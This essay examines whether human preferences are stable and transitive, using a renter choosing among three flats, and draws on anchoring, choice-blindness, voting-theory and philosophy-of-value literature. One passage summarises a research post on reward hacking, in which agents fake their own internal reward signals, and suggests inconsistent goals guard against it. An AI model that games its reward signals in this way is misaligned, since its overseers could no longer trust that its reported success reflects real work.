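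Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all their past choices and believed in transitivity would never violate it, however arbitrary their first choice was. Suppose a letting agent asks one renter whether they would pay $900 a month for flat C, and asks another whether they would pay $1,500. The first renter then offers $950 for C, $1,050 for B and $1,150 for A. The second offers $1,400, $1,550 and $1,700. Both rank the flats in the same order and neither has cyclic preferences, but only the second would take A at $1,300. The lack of a cycle is therefore weak evidence that the prices reflect settled values.

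The usual size of the effect of arbitrary numbers is less certain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and none on the prices they put on lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the results differed. In their first study, the correlation between the arbitrary number and the price was 0.12 to 0.29 for goods like those in the original experiment, where it had been 0.32 to 0.52. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered between 26% and 81% more for these goods than those in the bottom fifth. The effect was similar whether the number came from a social security number or a deck of cards, and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory.

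Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. *50 Years of Anchoring* covers 2,603 results on judgments of many kinds and finds a large effect, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between people given high and low numbers. But its published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports weak or no effects when the numbers are random or when people have a financial incentive to answer well, and both conditions applied in the keyboard experiment. Maniadis, however, summarising the studies of prices, reports that incentives made no discernible difference in them.

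Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of the noise experiments and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. On balance, the effect on prices looks real, but the keyboard figures probably exaggerate it.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

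In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but in some trials used a card trick to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

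Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In a supermarket, their group had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched them before the shoppers explained their choice. The shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the switches. In a later study of moral opinions, experimenters altered two statements to reverse what each participant had agreed with, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the altered statements. A false explanation can also affect later choices. When people who had accepted a swapped face saw the same pair again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

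Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the faces experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected the swap in 80% of those cases. The effect replicates, but it depends heavily on how much attention people pay to how they choose. The renter might also notice more if an adviser asked what went through their mind during each comparison instead of asking for reasons.

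Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist who has worked with Johansson and Hall, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He thinks people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to report. The mind improvises each thought as it is needed, so fluently that people mistake the improvisation for a description of something deeper. Chater begins with Anna Karenina. Beyond what Tolstoy wrote, there is no fact about why she threw herself under the train. Chater argues that a real Anna who survived and explained herself would only be giving one more interpretation. In his view, people still have recognisable characters because each improvisation draws on earlier ones.

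Wentworth and Lorell also compare values to fiction, but they think people's reward signals constrain the story, so someone can be wrong about their values. If Chater is right, the renter can't be wrong in this way, because there is no deeper fact about what they value.

Choice blindness alone doesn't show that people have no stable values. Someone can miss a swap because the two faces appealed to them about equally or because nothing depended on the choice. People who invent reasons for a choice clearly don't observe what caused it, but Wentworth and Lorell could accept this, since they already think people know their own values badly. Chater's appeal to past improvisations also brings back some of the stability he denies. Suppose the renter has taken a bright flat every time they moved in the last twenty years, each time partly because they had done so before. Even if nothing lies beneath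 this habit, as Chater would say, it is stable, and knowing about it would help the friend who has to sign the lease.

### Preferences that settle with experience

If people build on their earlier choices, their preferences should become steadier in familiar areas. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of parents buying a pushchair. A first-time buyer doesn't know whether they want a heavy, stable one or a light one, but a parent who has already owned a heavy one is quite sure they want a light one.

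Hoeffler and Ariely tested this with unpleasant sounds, because students were unlikely to have preferences about them already. The sounds differed in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for listening. Before the main test, some students only read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs that had either one plainly better option or a real trade-off. All the students then compared ten new sounds in every possible pair. Preferences settled fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and choosing repeatedly also made preferences steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the economists are right about experienced consumers and the psychologists are right about beginners.

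This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people construct every preference from scratch, but a preference can become steady without the person having discovered anything. The people in the noise experiments had nine rounds of practice, and their prices still depended on the number they had started with. A renter who has lived in six flats will probably give steadier answers than someone renting for the first time, but a different first flat might have led to different and equally steady answers. It would be better evidence of discovery if people would reach the same preferences from any starting point. That is harder to test than steadiness, because we can't observe the same person with two different histories.

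### When the question carries information

Sometimes it makes sense for people's answers to change with the way a question is put. Craig McKenzie and colleagues argued in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (2018) that the way somebody presents a choice often carries information, and that a reasonable person will use it. A new employee may take automatic enrolment in a retirement plan as a sign that the employer recommends saving. If so, the large effect of the default needn't mean that employees have no view about saving or that they are too lazy to fill in a form.

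The same idea can explain some of the preference reversals that occur when people judge options together rather than separately. Ariely and colleagues describe a study with two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for driving under the influence. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first one higher, but people who saw them side by side preferred the second. A voter who sees only the first candidate has no way to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. Seeing the second candidate gives the voter a standard of comparison, which can reverse the preference without changing the voter's values.

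The other experiments are harder to explain this way. A social security number carries no information about how much someone would enjoy a keyboard, although some people may think it does. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants said they considered the number informative. But people who priced the noise had already heard it, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw the full odds and prizes both when they chose and when they priced. One of those students said the long shot seemed worth something different by itself because he wasn't comparing it with anything, but the other bet could hardly have taught him anything about odds he could already read.

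Suppose the renter sees flats A and B on Monday, B and C on Wednesday, and C and A on Friday. They may learn more about what their rent can buy at each viewing, so they may know less when they make the first choice than when they make the last. Once they have seen all three flats, they have little left to learn from comparing them. If they look at the pairs again and still choose in a cycle, new information is unlikely to be the cause.

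### What stays the same when the question changes

Itamar Simonson thinks research on constructed preferences focuses too much on the moment of choice. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argues that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like some things more than others. These dispositions can lie dormant until the person comes across the thing. A hotel guest might pick the medium pillow because it's in the middle of the menu, but its place on the menu won't determine how well they sleep on it.

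One result from *Coherent Arbitrariness* fits this idea. After 90 students had priced the noise, they ranked it among everyday annoyances such as narrowly missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Students with high social security numbers had asked for $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and those with low numbers for $3.55. But their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise, so both groups seemed to find it about equally annoying.

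The same trouble appears when no money is involved. In the last experiment, people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Some first considered the drink against one minute of noise, and others against three minutes. On average, the first group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group 162 seconds. Both groups accepted longer noises to avoid larger drinks, so they were consistent about more being worse, but they had no fixed rate for trading one unpleasant thing against the other.

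The preferences that shift in these experiments are mostly about trade-offs, such as odds against prizes or noise against money. People are much steadier when the answer doesn't need a trade-off, as when they say that a minute of noise is worse than ten seconds. So the experiments support a narrower conclusion than Chater's. People's preferences are unstable when the options are close or unfamiliar and choosing means weighing unlike things. People could still have stable values about many other comparisons, and stable basic concerns, such as wanting to avoid pain, that don't settle every trade-off.

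The renter's preferences among the three flats may well be unstable in this way, since each flat is better in some way and worse in another. But the renter would presumably take any of them over a damp basement two hours from work, however an agent put the question, so the friend with the lease can turn down the basement with some confidence. To choose between A, B and C, the friend might do better to phone the renter and work through how much extra rent a brighter room is worth. Gregory and colleagues recommend this approach for surveys about the environment, and compare the people who design such surveys to architects rather than archaeologists.

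## The view that the values themselves conflict

Suppose the friend with the lease does phone the renter, who answers every question clearly. The renter cares about a short commute, light and quiet, and has visited all three flats often enough to know how they compare on each. The renter still chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Some philosophers and economists would say this is because the renter has several values and no rule that combines them into one ranking.

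| What the renter cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | A | B | C |
| Light | B | C | A |
| Quiet | C | A | B |

Suppose the renter chooses whichever of two flats is better on most criteria. A beats B on commute and quiet, B beats C on commute and light, and C beats A on light and quiet. Each row of the table is a transitive ranking, and the renter is not mistaken about any flat. But choosing by the majority of criteria still produces the cycle.

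### From elections to a single person

The puzzle is better known from elections, where it is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three voters replace the three criteria, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. No such rule can always produce a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimous agreement, decide each pair only by how the voters rank that pair, and avoid giving one voter all the power. The renter would give one voter all the power by, for example, always going by the commute, however dark or noisy the flat. But the theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings.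 A renter who knows how many minutes of travel a brighter room is worth can add everything up and get a transitive ranking, so the case for conflict depends on the renter having no such exchange rate.

To test whether individuals really choose in this way, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners described by intelligence, looks and wealth (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 1954). Partner *x* was more intelligent than *y*, and *y* more than *z*. In looks the order was *y*, *z*, *x*, and in wealth it was *z*, *x*, *y*. These are the same three patterns as in the flats example. The students saw two partners at a time and had to pick one.

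Seventeen students (27%) chose in a cycle. All of them chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, as they would if they went by the majority of criteria. May concluded that the question was now when transitivity fails, rather than whether it does. He also thought that utility theory could not describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. These are broad conclusions to draw from 17 students choosing between hypothetical spouses, especially since the other 45 did not choose in a cycle.

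### Fixed values that still produce a cycle

Broome's reply to the example of the three cars might suggest that keeping each option's value fixed is enough to guarantee transitivity. The philosopher Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, shows that it isn't. His example involves three people and three kinds of fruit, but his numbers also fit the flats:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
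| Commute | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Quiet | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Muñoz separates three assumptions. Write *V*<sub>B</sub>(A) for the value of A when we compare it with B.

- A is better than B exactly when *V*<sub>B</sub>(A) is higher than *V*<sub>A</sub>(B).
- An option has the same value whatever we compare it with, so *V*<sub>B</sub>(A) = *V*<sub>C</sub>(A).
- Values line up like numbers, so that each one has a place on a single scale.

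The three assumptions together imply transitivity, but the first two alone do not. Flat A's value can be the triple (10, 0, 1) in every comparison. If a triple ranks above another when it is higher in most places, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though no flat's triple has changed. Adding the numbers instead would give a transitive ranking of A, B, C, because it puts each flat back on a single scale.

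Muñoz doesn't recommend choosing whichever option is better on most criteria. That rule ignores the sizes of the differences, so C would still beat A if A's advantage on commute were a million times larger. He calls it ridiculous to insist that an option must be better overall when it is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third. The three-criteria example therefore explains how a well-informed renter could form cyclic preferences, but it doesn't give them a good reason to keep those preferences.

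Other rules are easier to sympathise with. The philosopher Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents the word "ertnog" for such a rule. One thing is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Take three objects that are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second because it is heavier, and the second is more ertnog than the third for the same reason, but the third is more ertnog than the first because it is two inches taller.

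Muñoz finds the same structure in a choice Larry Temkin faced when buying a house. Temkin could have no fireplace, a fairly comfortable one for $800, or a very comfortable one for $1,100. The cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, and the better one seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. The preference is based on cost when the price difference is large and on comfort when it is small. People often overspend this way. A shop that offers the upgrade only after the buyer has agreed to the cheaper fireplace can get $1,100 from someone who would have refused to pay that much at the start.

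### Considerations that matter only in some comparisons

Temkin thinks that cycles arise because different considerations matter in different comparisons. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), he describes two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether they would rather have a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether they would rather have two years of torture and then fifteen mosquito bites a month for a very long life, or no torture and sixteen bites a month. He estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra monthly bite in the second.

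These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. We can start with the life that includes two years of torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and several times longer. According to the first answer, every step makes the life worse. Eventually the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. By transitivity, the life with the extra bites should then be worse than the life with the torture, but according to the second answer it is much better.

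Temkin's explanation is that people roughly multiply intensity by duration when two pains are similar, but not when one pain would ruin a life and the other would hardly affect it. He calls this the Essentially Comparative View, which holds that the factors that determine how good an option is can depend on what it is compared with. In the flats example, by contrast, commute, light and quiet count equally in every comparison.

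Muñoz doubts that such cases require values to shift. He considers a chain of 100 populations, each ten times larger than the one before, in which quality of life falls from 100 points per person to 1. Each population has a fixed score with two parts, its average and its total wellbeing. The population with the higher total wins unless the averages differ by at least 99 points, in which case the one with the higher average wins. Each population then beats the one before it, but the first beats the last. Muñoz prefers this description because the last population's enormous total is still something good about it, even when it doesn't affect the result.

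It is unclear how far we should trust people's judgments about these chains. If the pain took 50 steps to fade and lasted twice as long at each step, the last life would go on for over 100,000 times the age of the universe. Temkin replies that the same argument works with many people living at once instead of one very long life. But Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, knew of only one study of the many-person judgments, and only a minority of its respondents accepted both judgments the argument needs. Temkin's estimates for the pain case imply that over 90% of people would accept both judgments there.

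Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, constructs similar chains that mix good and bad experiences. Someone who gives up transitivity to accommodate these chains would have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel considers impossible.

Temkin has also become more cautious. He used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now says only that transitivity and the two judgments about pain can't all be right, and compares himself to a juggler who can't keep all the balls in the air but can't bear to drop any of them.

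Even if Temkin is right that the alternatives affect an option's value, a cycle doesn't follow. Handfield points out that Temkin's comparisons involve different sets of available options. A might be better than B, and C better than A, when only the two being compared are available, while the ranking is transitive when all three are available. The renter chose from a different pair each day, and might still have a clear favourite if choosing from all three flats at once.

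### Whether "better than" is transitive by its meaning

Broome thinks no example could show a cycle in what is better. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), he calls the transitivity of "better than" a fact of logic, because the comparative form of any property is transitive. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, support this with an example from the philosopher Wheeler. Suppose someone invents the word "glof" and truthfully tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can work out that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

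Handfield's "more ertnog than" looks like a counterexample because it is a cyclic comparative. Dorr and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which people could, with some effort, use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues say that "more westerly", used this way, wouldn't be a real comparative, because its meaning wouldn't come from combining "westerly" with "more". The same reply works for "more ertnog than", since Handfield never says what it is for something to be ertnog.

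Temkin grants that people can use "better than" so that it is transitive by definition. But he thinks another use matters more, in which A is better than B if there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing them. Whether this second relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are. Temkin seems right about this, because even if we reserved the word "better" for a transitive relation, we would still have to ask whether our reasons always support a transitive ranking.

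Broome's claim is about which things are better, not about what people prefer. He treats the transitivity of preferences separately, as an axiom about rational people. If he is right, the renter's three preferences can't all match the truth about which flat is better, but the renter can still have all three.

Voorhoeve's objection to cycles is more practical. If the renter's beliefs about which flat is better form a cycle, they rule out every flat and so can't guide the renter's choice.

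### Wanting a painting and wanting none

Values can also conflict over a single option. Suppose someone wants a painting in their office and also wants no painting there. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every other statement, so if we accept that people have contradictory preferences, we may have to accept that they prefer everything.

In the proof of this "preference explosion", Pref φ means "I prefer φ to not-φ", φ is having the painting, and ψ can be anything. The proof uses the seemingly natural rule that someone who prefers not-φ does not prefer φ.

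1. Pref φ and Pref not-φ. (This is the assumption.)
2. Pref φ. (This is the first half of line 1.)
3. Pref φ or Pref ψ. (This follows from line 2, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.)
4. Pref not-φ. (This is the second half of line 1.)
5. It is not the case that Pref φ. (This follows from line 4 by the rule.)
6. Pref ψ. (This follows from lines 3 and 5.)

Since ψ could be killing a puppy, anyone who is torn about a painting apparently wants to kill a puppy.

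One proposal is to reject the last step, disjunctive syllogism, which infers "Q" from "P or Q" and "not P". The proponent thinks this step is reliable whenever preferences are consistent, which they usually are, and borrows an analogy from the philosopher Graham Priest. If all ants are bugs but some bugs aren't ants, we can infer that there are fewer ants than bugs when the number of bugs is finite, but not when there are infinitely many ants. The proof is also suspicious because our only reason to believe line 3 is line 2. Once line 5 contradicts line 2, we have no reason left to think that the person wants either the painting or ψ.

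Rejecting disjunctive syllogism blocks the conclusion about the puppy, but it leaves lines 2 and 5 in place, so the person both does and doesn't prefer to have the painting. It seems simpler to reject the rule about preference. The proponent defends the rule by taking "I prefer φ" to mean "if I had to choose between φ and not-φ, I would certainly choose φ". But in that sense nobody can have both preferences, since nobody would certainly hang the painting and certainly leave the wall bare. If "prefer" instead means feeling some pull towards an option, the rule is false, because a person can be drawn to both the bare wall and the painting. Classical logic can handle the case on either reading of "prefer".

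A commenter replied that the contradiction goes away if we include time and context. People prefer the painting in some conditions and the bare wall in others, and they look inconsistent only if we expect the same preferences in all conditions. The proponent answered that they had felt both preferences at the same moment, especially about how things look. This is a good answer about time, but the two wants may still be about different features of the painting, like John's two wants about the cinema, and so not contradict each other.

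### A person as several agents

The proponent of the new logic also thought it quite plausible that a person consists of several agents who sometimes disagree. On this view, each agent has its own goals, and the person's behaviour depends on which agent has the most influence at the time.

Suppose Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. These goals rarely conflict, but then his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. If he eats it, he may feel guilty and give money to an animal charity afterwards. If he refuses, he may go out of his way to show he is grateful for everything else. Either way, the goal he didn't act on continues to affect what he does. Bob may still have an overall ranking, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) notes that one option may rank above another even if what we gain by choosing it doesn't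 cancel what we lose.

In 2026, a researcher in the MATS programme, mentored by Richard Ngo, proposed that such conflicts are useful. The post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* starts from a problem like wireheading. An agent has access only to its own internal signals, so it could fake them instead of changing the world. The researcher asks what stops people from doing this.

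Its main example is Alice, who wants to be successful but can only judge her success by how successful she feels. A rejection would hurt, so instead of applying to a prestigious university, she chooses a worse one that will certainly accept her. If she also wants her friend to think she is successful, she feels guilty about avoiding the harder application and applies, which makes her more successful in fact. In the proposed model, Alice has two sets of preferences and draws one at random each time she acts, with probabilities that reflect how strongly she identifies with each. The random draw protects her in case the set she identifies with most is a bad guide.

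The example supports having more than one goal, but it less clearly supports inconsistency. Suppose applying lowers Alice's feeling of success by 2 and raises her sense of her friend's opinion by 3. If she gives the two goals equal weight and adds them, applying is worth +1 and she always applies. If she draws one goal at random with equal probability, she applies only half the time. A commenter similarly asked whether the two goals could fit into a single utility function. Alice could also game the second goal as easily as the first, for instance by lying to her friend.

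Another commenter thought that people often game their own rewards, and that when they don't, it's because they care about doing the real thing. The researcher agreed that gaming is the default, and said the puzzle is why people don't do it until it kills them.

The idea of drawing a goal at random fits inconsistent choices rather well. Suppose that each time the renter compares two flats, they think about only one of commute, light and quiet, each equally likely to come to mind. They will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. The chance of making all three choices is (⅔)³, or about 30%. The chance of the reverse cycle is (⅓)³, or about 4%. So a renter who never counts how many criteria favour each flat will often make the same choices as one who goes by the majority.

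In this example, each component is coherent and only the combination fails, but real components may contain conflicts of their own. A renter's wish for light may include wishes for morning sun and for a bright desk in the evening, and different flats may satisfy each. Someone who parties at night and regrets it in the morning seems to have a short-sighted motive and a far-sighted one. We might expect the far-sighted motive to win in the end if it alone gives the person a reason to plan against the other. But partying can also become part of someone's identity and social life, and then the motive to party gives them reasons to plan ahead too.

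Subagents can also explain too much. Suppose we want a majority of subagents to prefer A to B. We can add one that ranks the flats A, B, C and another that ranks them C, A, B. Both put A above B, and they cancel out on the other two pairs. If we add such a pair of subagents for every choice we observe, we can account for any choices between two flats, including the reverse cycle. Subagents therefore explain the renter's cycle only if we have separate evidence of them. The renter could provide it by ranking the flats for commute alone, then for light alone, then for quiet alone.

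### Gaps instead of conflicts

Having several values and no fixed weights for them may leave some pairs of options unranked rather than lead to a cycle. In an example from Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz calls such options incomparable. The renter could test for this by asking whether $10 off the rent of flat A would settle the choice between A and B.

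Philosophers disagree about these cases. Ruth Chang thinks the two careers are "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. Broome thinks such comparisons are vague because nothing settles exactly how much each consideration weighs (*Is incommensurability vagueness?*, 1997). A secure job is better than an adventurous one if it pays enough, and worse if it pays little enough. For salaries in between, it may be neither true nor false that the secure job is better. Dorr and colleagues argue that there are no real gaps in comparability. All of them accept that "better than" is transitive, at least for the sake of this argument.

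Suppose the renter prefers one flat to another only if it is better in all three respects. This rule can't produce a cycle, because if one flat beats a second in every respect and the second beats a third in every respect, the first also beats the third. The rule ranks A, B and C above the damp basement but doesn't rank them against each other. The friend could then sign for any of the three without going against the renter's preferences.

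The renter would still have to choose somewhere to live, and gaps in their ranking can make their choices look like a cycle. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that people reasonably stay with what they have when they can't rank the alternatives. Suppose that on separate occasions the renter has reserved A and is offered B, has reserved B and is offered C, and has reserved C and is offered A, and each time keeps the reservation. Someone who wrote down only the choices would see A over B, B over C and C over A, but the renter has no preference within any of these pairs and wouldn't pay to swap. Handfield thinks gaps are a less troubling conclusion than cycles, partly because many philosophers already accept gaps and partly because staying with what they have protects people from money pumps.

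May's students couldn't decline to choose, so some of them may have had gaps too. The table compares his result with the number of cycles we would expect from 62 students if they all chose in the same way.

| How each student chooses | Cycles that match the majority of criteria | Reverse cycles |
|---|---|---|
| By the majority of criteria | 62 | 0 |
| By one criterion, drawn at random for each pair | 18 | 2 |
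| By tossing a coin, because of gaps | 8 | 8 |
| By intelligence alone, but slipping one time in three | 9 | 5 |
| May's students | 17 | 0 |

Coin tosses fit May's results badly. Slips at any other rate also fit badly, since they would produce at most 9 of the cycles he found. The results fit well if every student drew a criterion at random, but they could also arise if 17 students went by the majority of criteria and 45 had ordinary rankings. Asking each student about the same pairs several times would help distinguish these explanations, because students who go by the majority should repeat their cycle, while students who draw a criterion at random should often change their answers.

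Letting people decline to choose would also help. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had some people choose between real goods and let others put off the choice at a small cost. When people could put it off, the choices they made were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. So at least some inconsistency comes from making people choose when they have no preference. A renter who would gladly pay to postpone the decision probably has a gap in their preferences. If they would instead pay to swap B for A, C for B and A for C, a gap can't explain the cycle, and a conflict between their values becomes more likely.

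## The view that preferences exist only in an observer's model

Slips, mistaken self-models, conflicts and gaps would all be facts about the renter, but some people think the cycle can be explained without any such fact. On their view, the renter saw two flats on three occasions and took one each time, and three events can't contradict each other. "The renter prefers A to B" is a description that an observer uses to summarise and predict what the renter does. If three such descriptions are inconsistent, the observer should first suspect that the descriptions are wrong.

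### Thermostats, burglar alarms and people

The 2009 LessWrong post *post your utility function* described a failed attempt to assign points to a list of things the writer wanted. The writer often wouldn't give up X for Y or Y for X, and two months later the numbers they had settled on looked completely wrong. They asked other people to share their own utility functions, but very few did. One commenter suggested that people can't reflect accurately on their preferences. Another claimed to be a collection of algorithms with no consistent winner. P.J. Eby thought there were no preferences to write down.

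Eby argued that brains use the idea of preference to predict the behaviour of other people, animals, and even gods and spirits. When observers notice that something tends to behave in a certain way, they conclude that it prefers that behaviour or its result. Eby called this a mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating something an observer attributes to an object as if it belonged to the object. For example, a thermostat that keeps its sensor reading close to its setting may seem to want a warm room, though only the person who made it ever wanted that. Eby thought that people are like thermostats in this respect, and that they also project preferences onto themselves.

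Vladimir Nesov replied that preference is a relation between a mind and the possible states of the world. A mind has a model of the world that includes its own possible actions. It uses the model to find an action with a good outcome, then carries it out, which brings the world into line with the plan. Eby objected that people only have access to their model of the world, so they can't represent how that model relates to the world itself. Nesov pointed out that someone can write down Newton's law of gravitation, which describes the Earth's orbit, on a piece of paper that is itself on the Earth.

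Another participant proposed a choice between your sister living happily on Mars, where you will never hear from her again, and your sister dying while a chatbot impersonates her in cheerful weekly conversations. Either way, you will forget that you chose. The participant would choose Mars without hesitation. Eby replied that this choice only avoids the pain of imagining the sister's death.

Eby is right that people evaluate a future by reacting to what they imagine, because it hasn't happened yet. But this doesn't show that they care only about their own reactions. The participant reacts differently to the two futures because the sister lives in one and dies in the other. Eby also accepted that a machine can contain knowledge about the world, but not that it can contain a preference, and it is hard to see why the two should differ. If a burglar alarm's wiring can count as knowing that something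 moved, it could also count as preferring that the police come. When the participant asked whether they disagreed about anything people would think or do, Eby said one could see the dispute as purely about language, plus a practical warning not to trust the experiences that preferences come from.

The view is more useful when it explains a particular inconsistency. One LessWrong writer considered people who would run out of a burning building but don't sign up for cryonics (having their bodies frozen in the hope of revival). If we infer a preference from each behaviour, these people both do and don't mind dying. The writer thought no single preference about death lay behind both behaviours. Fire makes people flee, but the thought of dying of old age doesn't make them sign up for cryonics. Likewise, the renter may have no single attitude to flat A behind all their choices, only a tendency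 to take it when the alternative is flat B.

### What stops observers from seeing whatever they like

Even if preferences exist only in an observer's model, observers aren't free to attribute any preference to anything, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" shows. Someone takes the intentional stance towards a thing when they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess player can predict a program's moves by asking what a good player would do, without knowing any of its code. The player could also make predictions from the program's design, or in principle from the physics of the computer, but that would take far more work.

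For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts what it does. The patterns that make the strategy work are real, because they allow a much shorter description than a list of everything the thing does. Wentworth and Lorell's test for values is similar, except that they try to compress the renter's reward signals instead of the renter's behaviour.

An observer who has seen the renter choose A over B and B over C will wrongly predict that the renter will choose A over C. But one wrong prediction doesn't make the strategy useless, since the observer may still correctly predict that the renter will refuse the damp basement and pay more for a brighter room. If two interpretations of the renter predict equally well, Dennett doesn't think there has to be a further fact about which one is true.

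### What economists attribute to people

Economists use preferences to explain choices, so they have long had a version of the same dispute. If preferences are just choices, as on one reading of Samuelson's proposal, then people who choose the same thing have the same preference. Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives a counterexample. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, whereas Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. An observer can infer their preferences only by assuming something about their beliefs, and vice versa.

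The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that preferences are states of mind. He thinks economists use the word for "total subjective comparative evaluations". A preference compares two options, as the person understands them, in every respect the person considers relevant. Economic theory also relies on preferences about things people can't choose. A player in a game has preferences among outcomes that only the other player can bring about, and a voter has a preference about who wins although no single voter decides it. Hausman thinks nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of all their alternatives, because producing one would be a remarkable intellectual achievement. In his view, the renter's cycle is a real and not very surprising fact about how the renter evaluates flats.

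In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner (2018) argues that economists don't share Hausman's conception of preferences as total evaluations, and that adopting it would be a mistake. He thinks they don't need an explicit definition of preference. Angner also objected that people don't form preferences by exhaustively weighing every consideration. Hausman replied that he never meant they did. He said that a total evaluation could rest on a whim, and that calling it an evaluation means only that it is a ranking that influences choices. This answers Angner's objection but weakens Hausman's claim, since a ranking that influences choices need not involve much judgment.

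Johanna Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* defends a version of revealed preference theory. In one example, someone drinks coffee one morning but tea the next, when they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. To describe this person with a stable ranking, an observer must split the options into coffee on an ordinary day, tea before an important meeting, and so on. The options soon become so detailed that people have no attitudes to them. The person likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm, but has probably never compared two complete states of the world that differ only in which hot drink they have.

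In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma therefore recommends two separate steps. The observer first describes the options in whatever detail captures the person's choices, then asks which mental states best explain the pattern. These will usually be attitudes to particular features of the options. Suppose a renter chooses between each pair of options by which is better on most criteria. The description that fits the choices might be "A when the alternative is B", but the renter's concern for commute, light and quiet explains them. If we insisted that each preference in the model is also a state of mind, we would look for an attitude to "A when the alternative is B", which the renter may not have.

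Hausman replies that preferences in Thoma's sense include choices that people would make but never have made. To claim that someone would make such a choice is to predict what they would do if they believed they had that option. Hausman thinks a disposition that depends on belief in this way is already a mental preference. He is probably right that Thoma hasn't reduced preferences to behaviour alone, but an observer can follow Thoma's two steps without settling whether he is.

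Guala takes a position between the two. He thinks that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Solubility is also a disposition, and calling salt soluble describes what it does in water without explaining how. Suppose Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times after it makes him ill. It is correct each time to say that he prefers not to eat it, even though the mechanism changes. He has a gut feeling the first time, remembers being ill and decides against it the second time, and refuses out of habit by the third.

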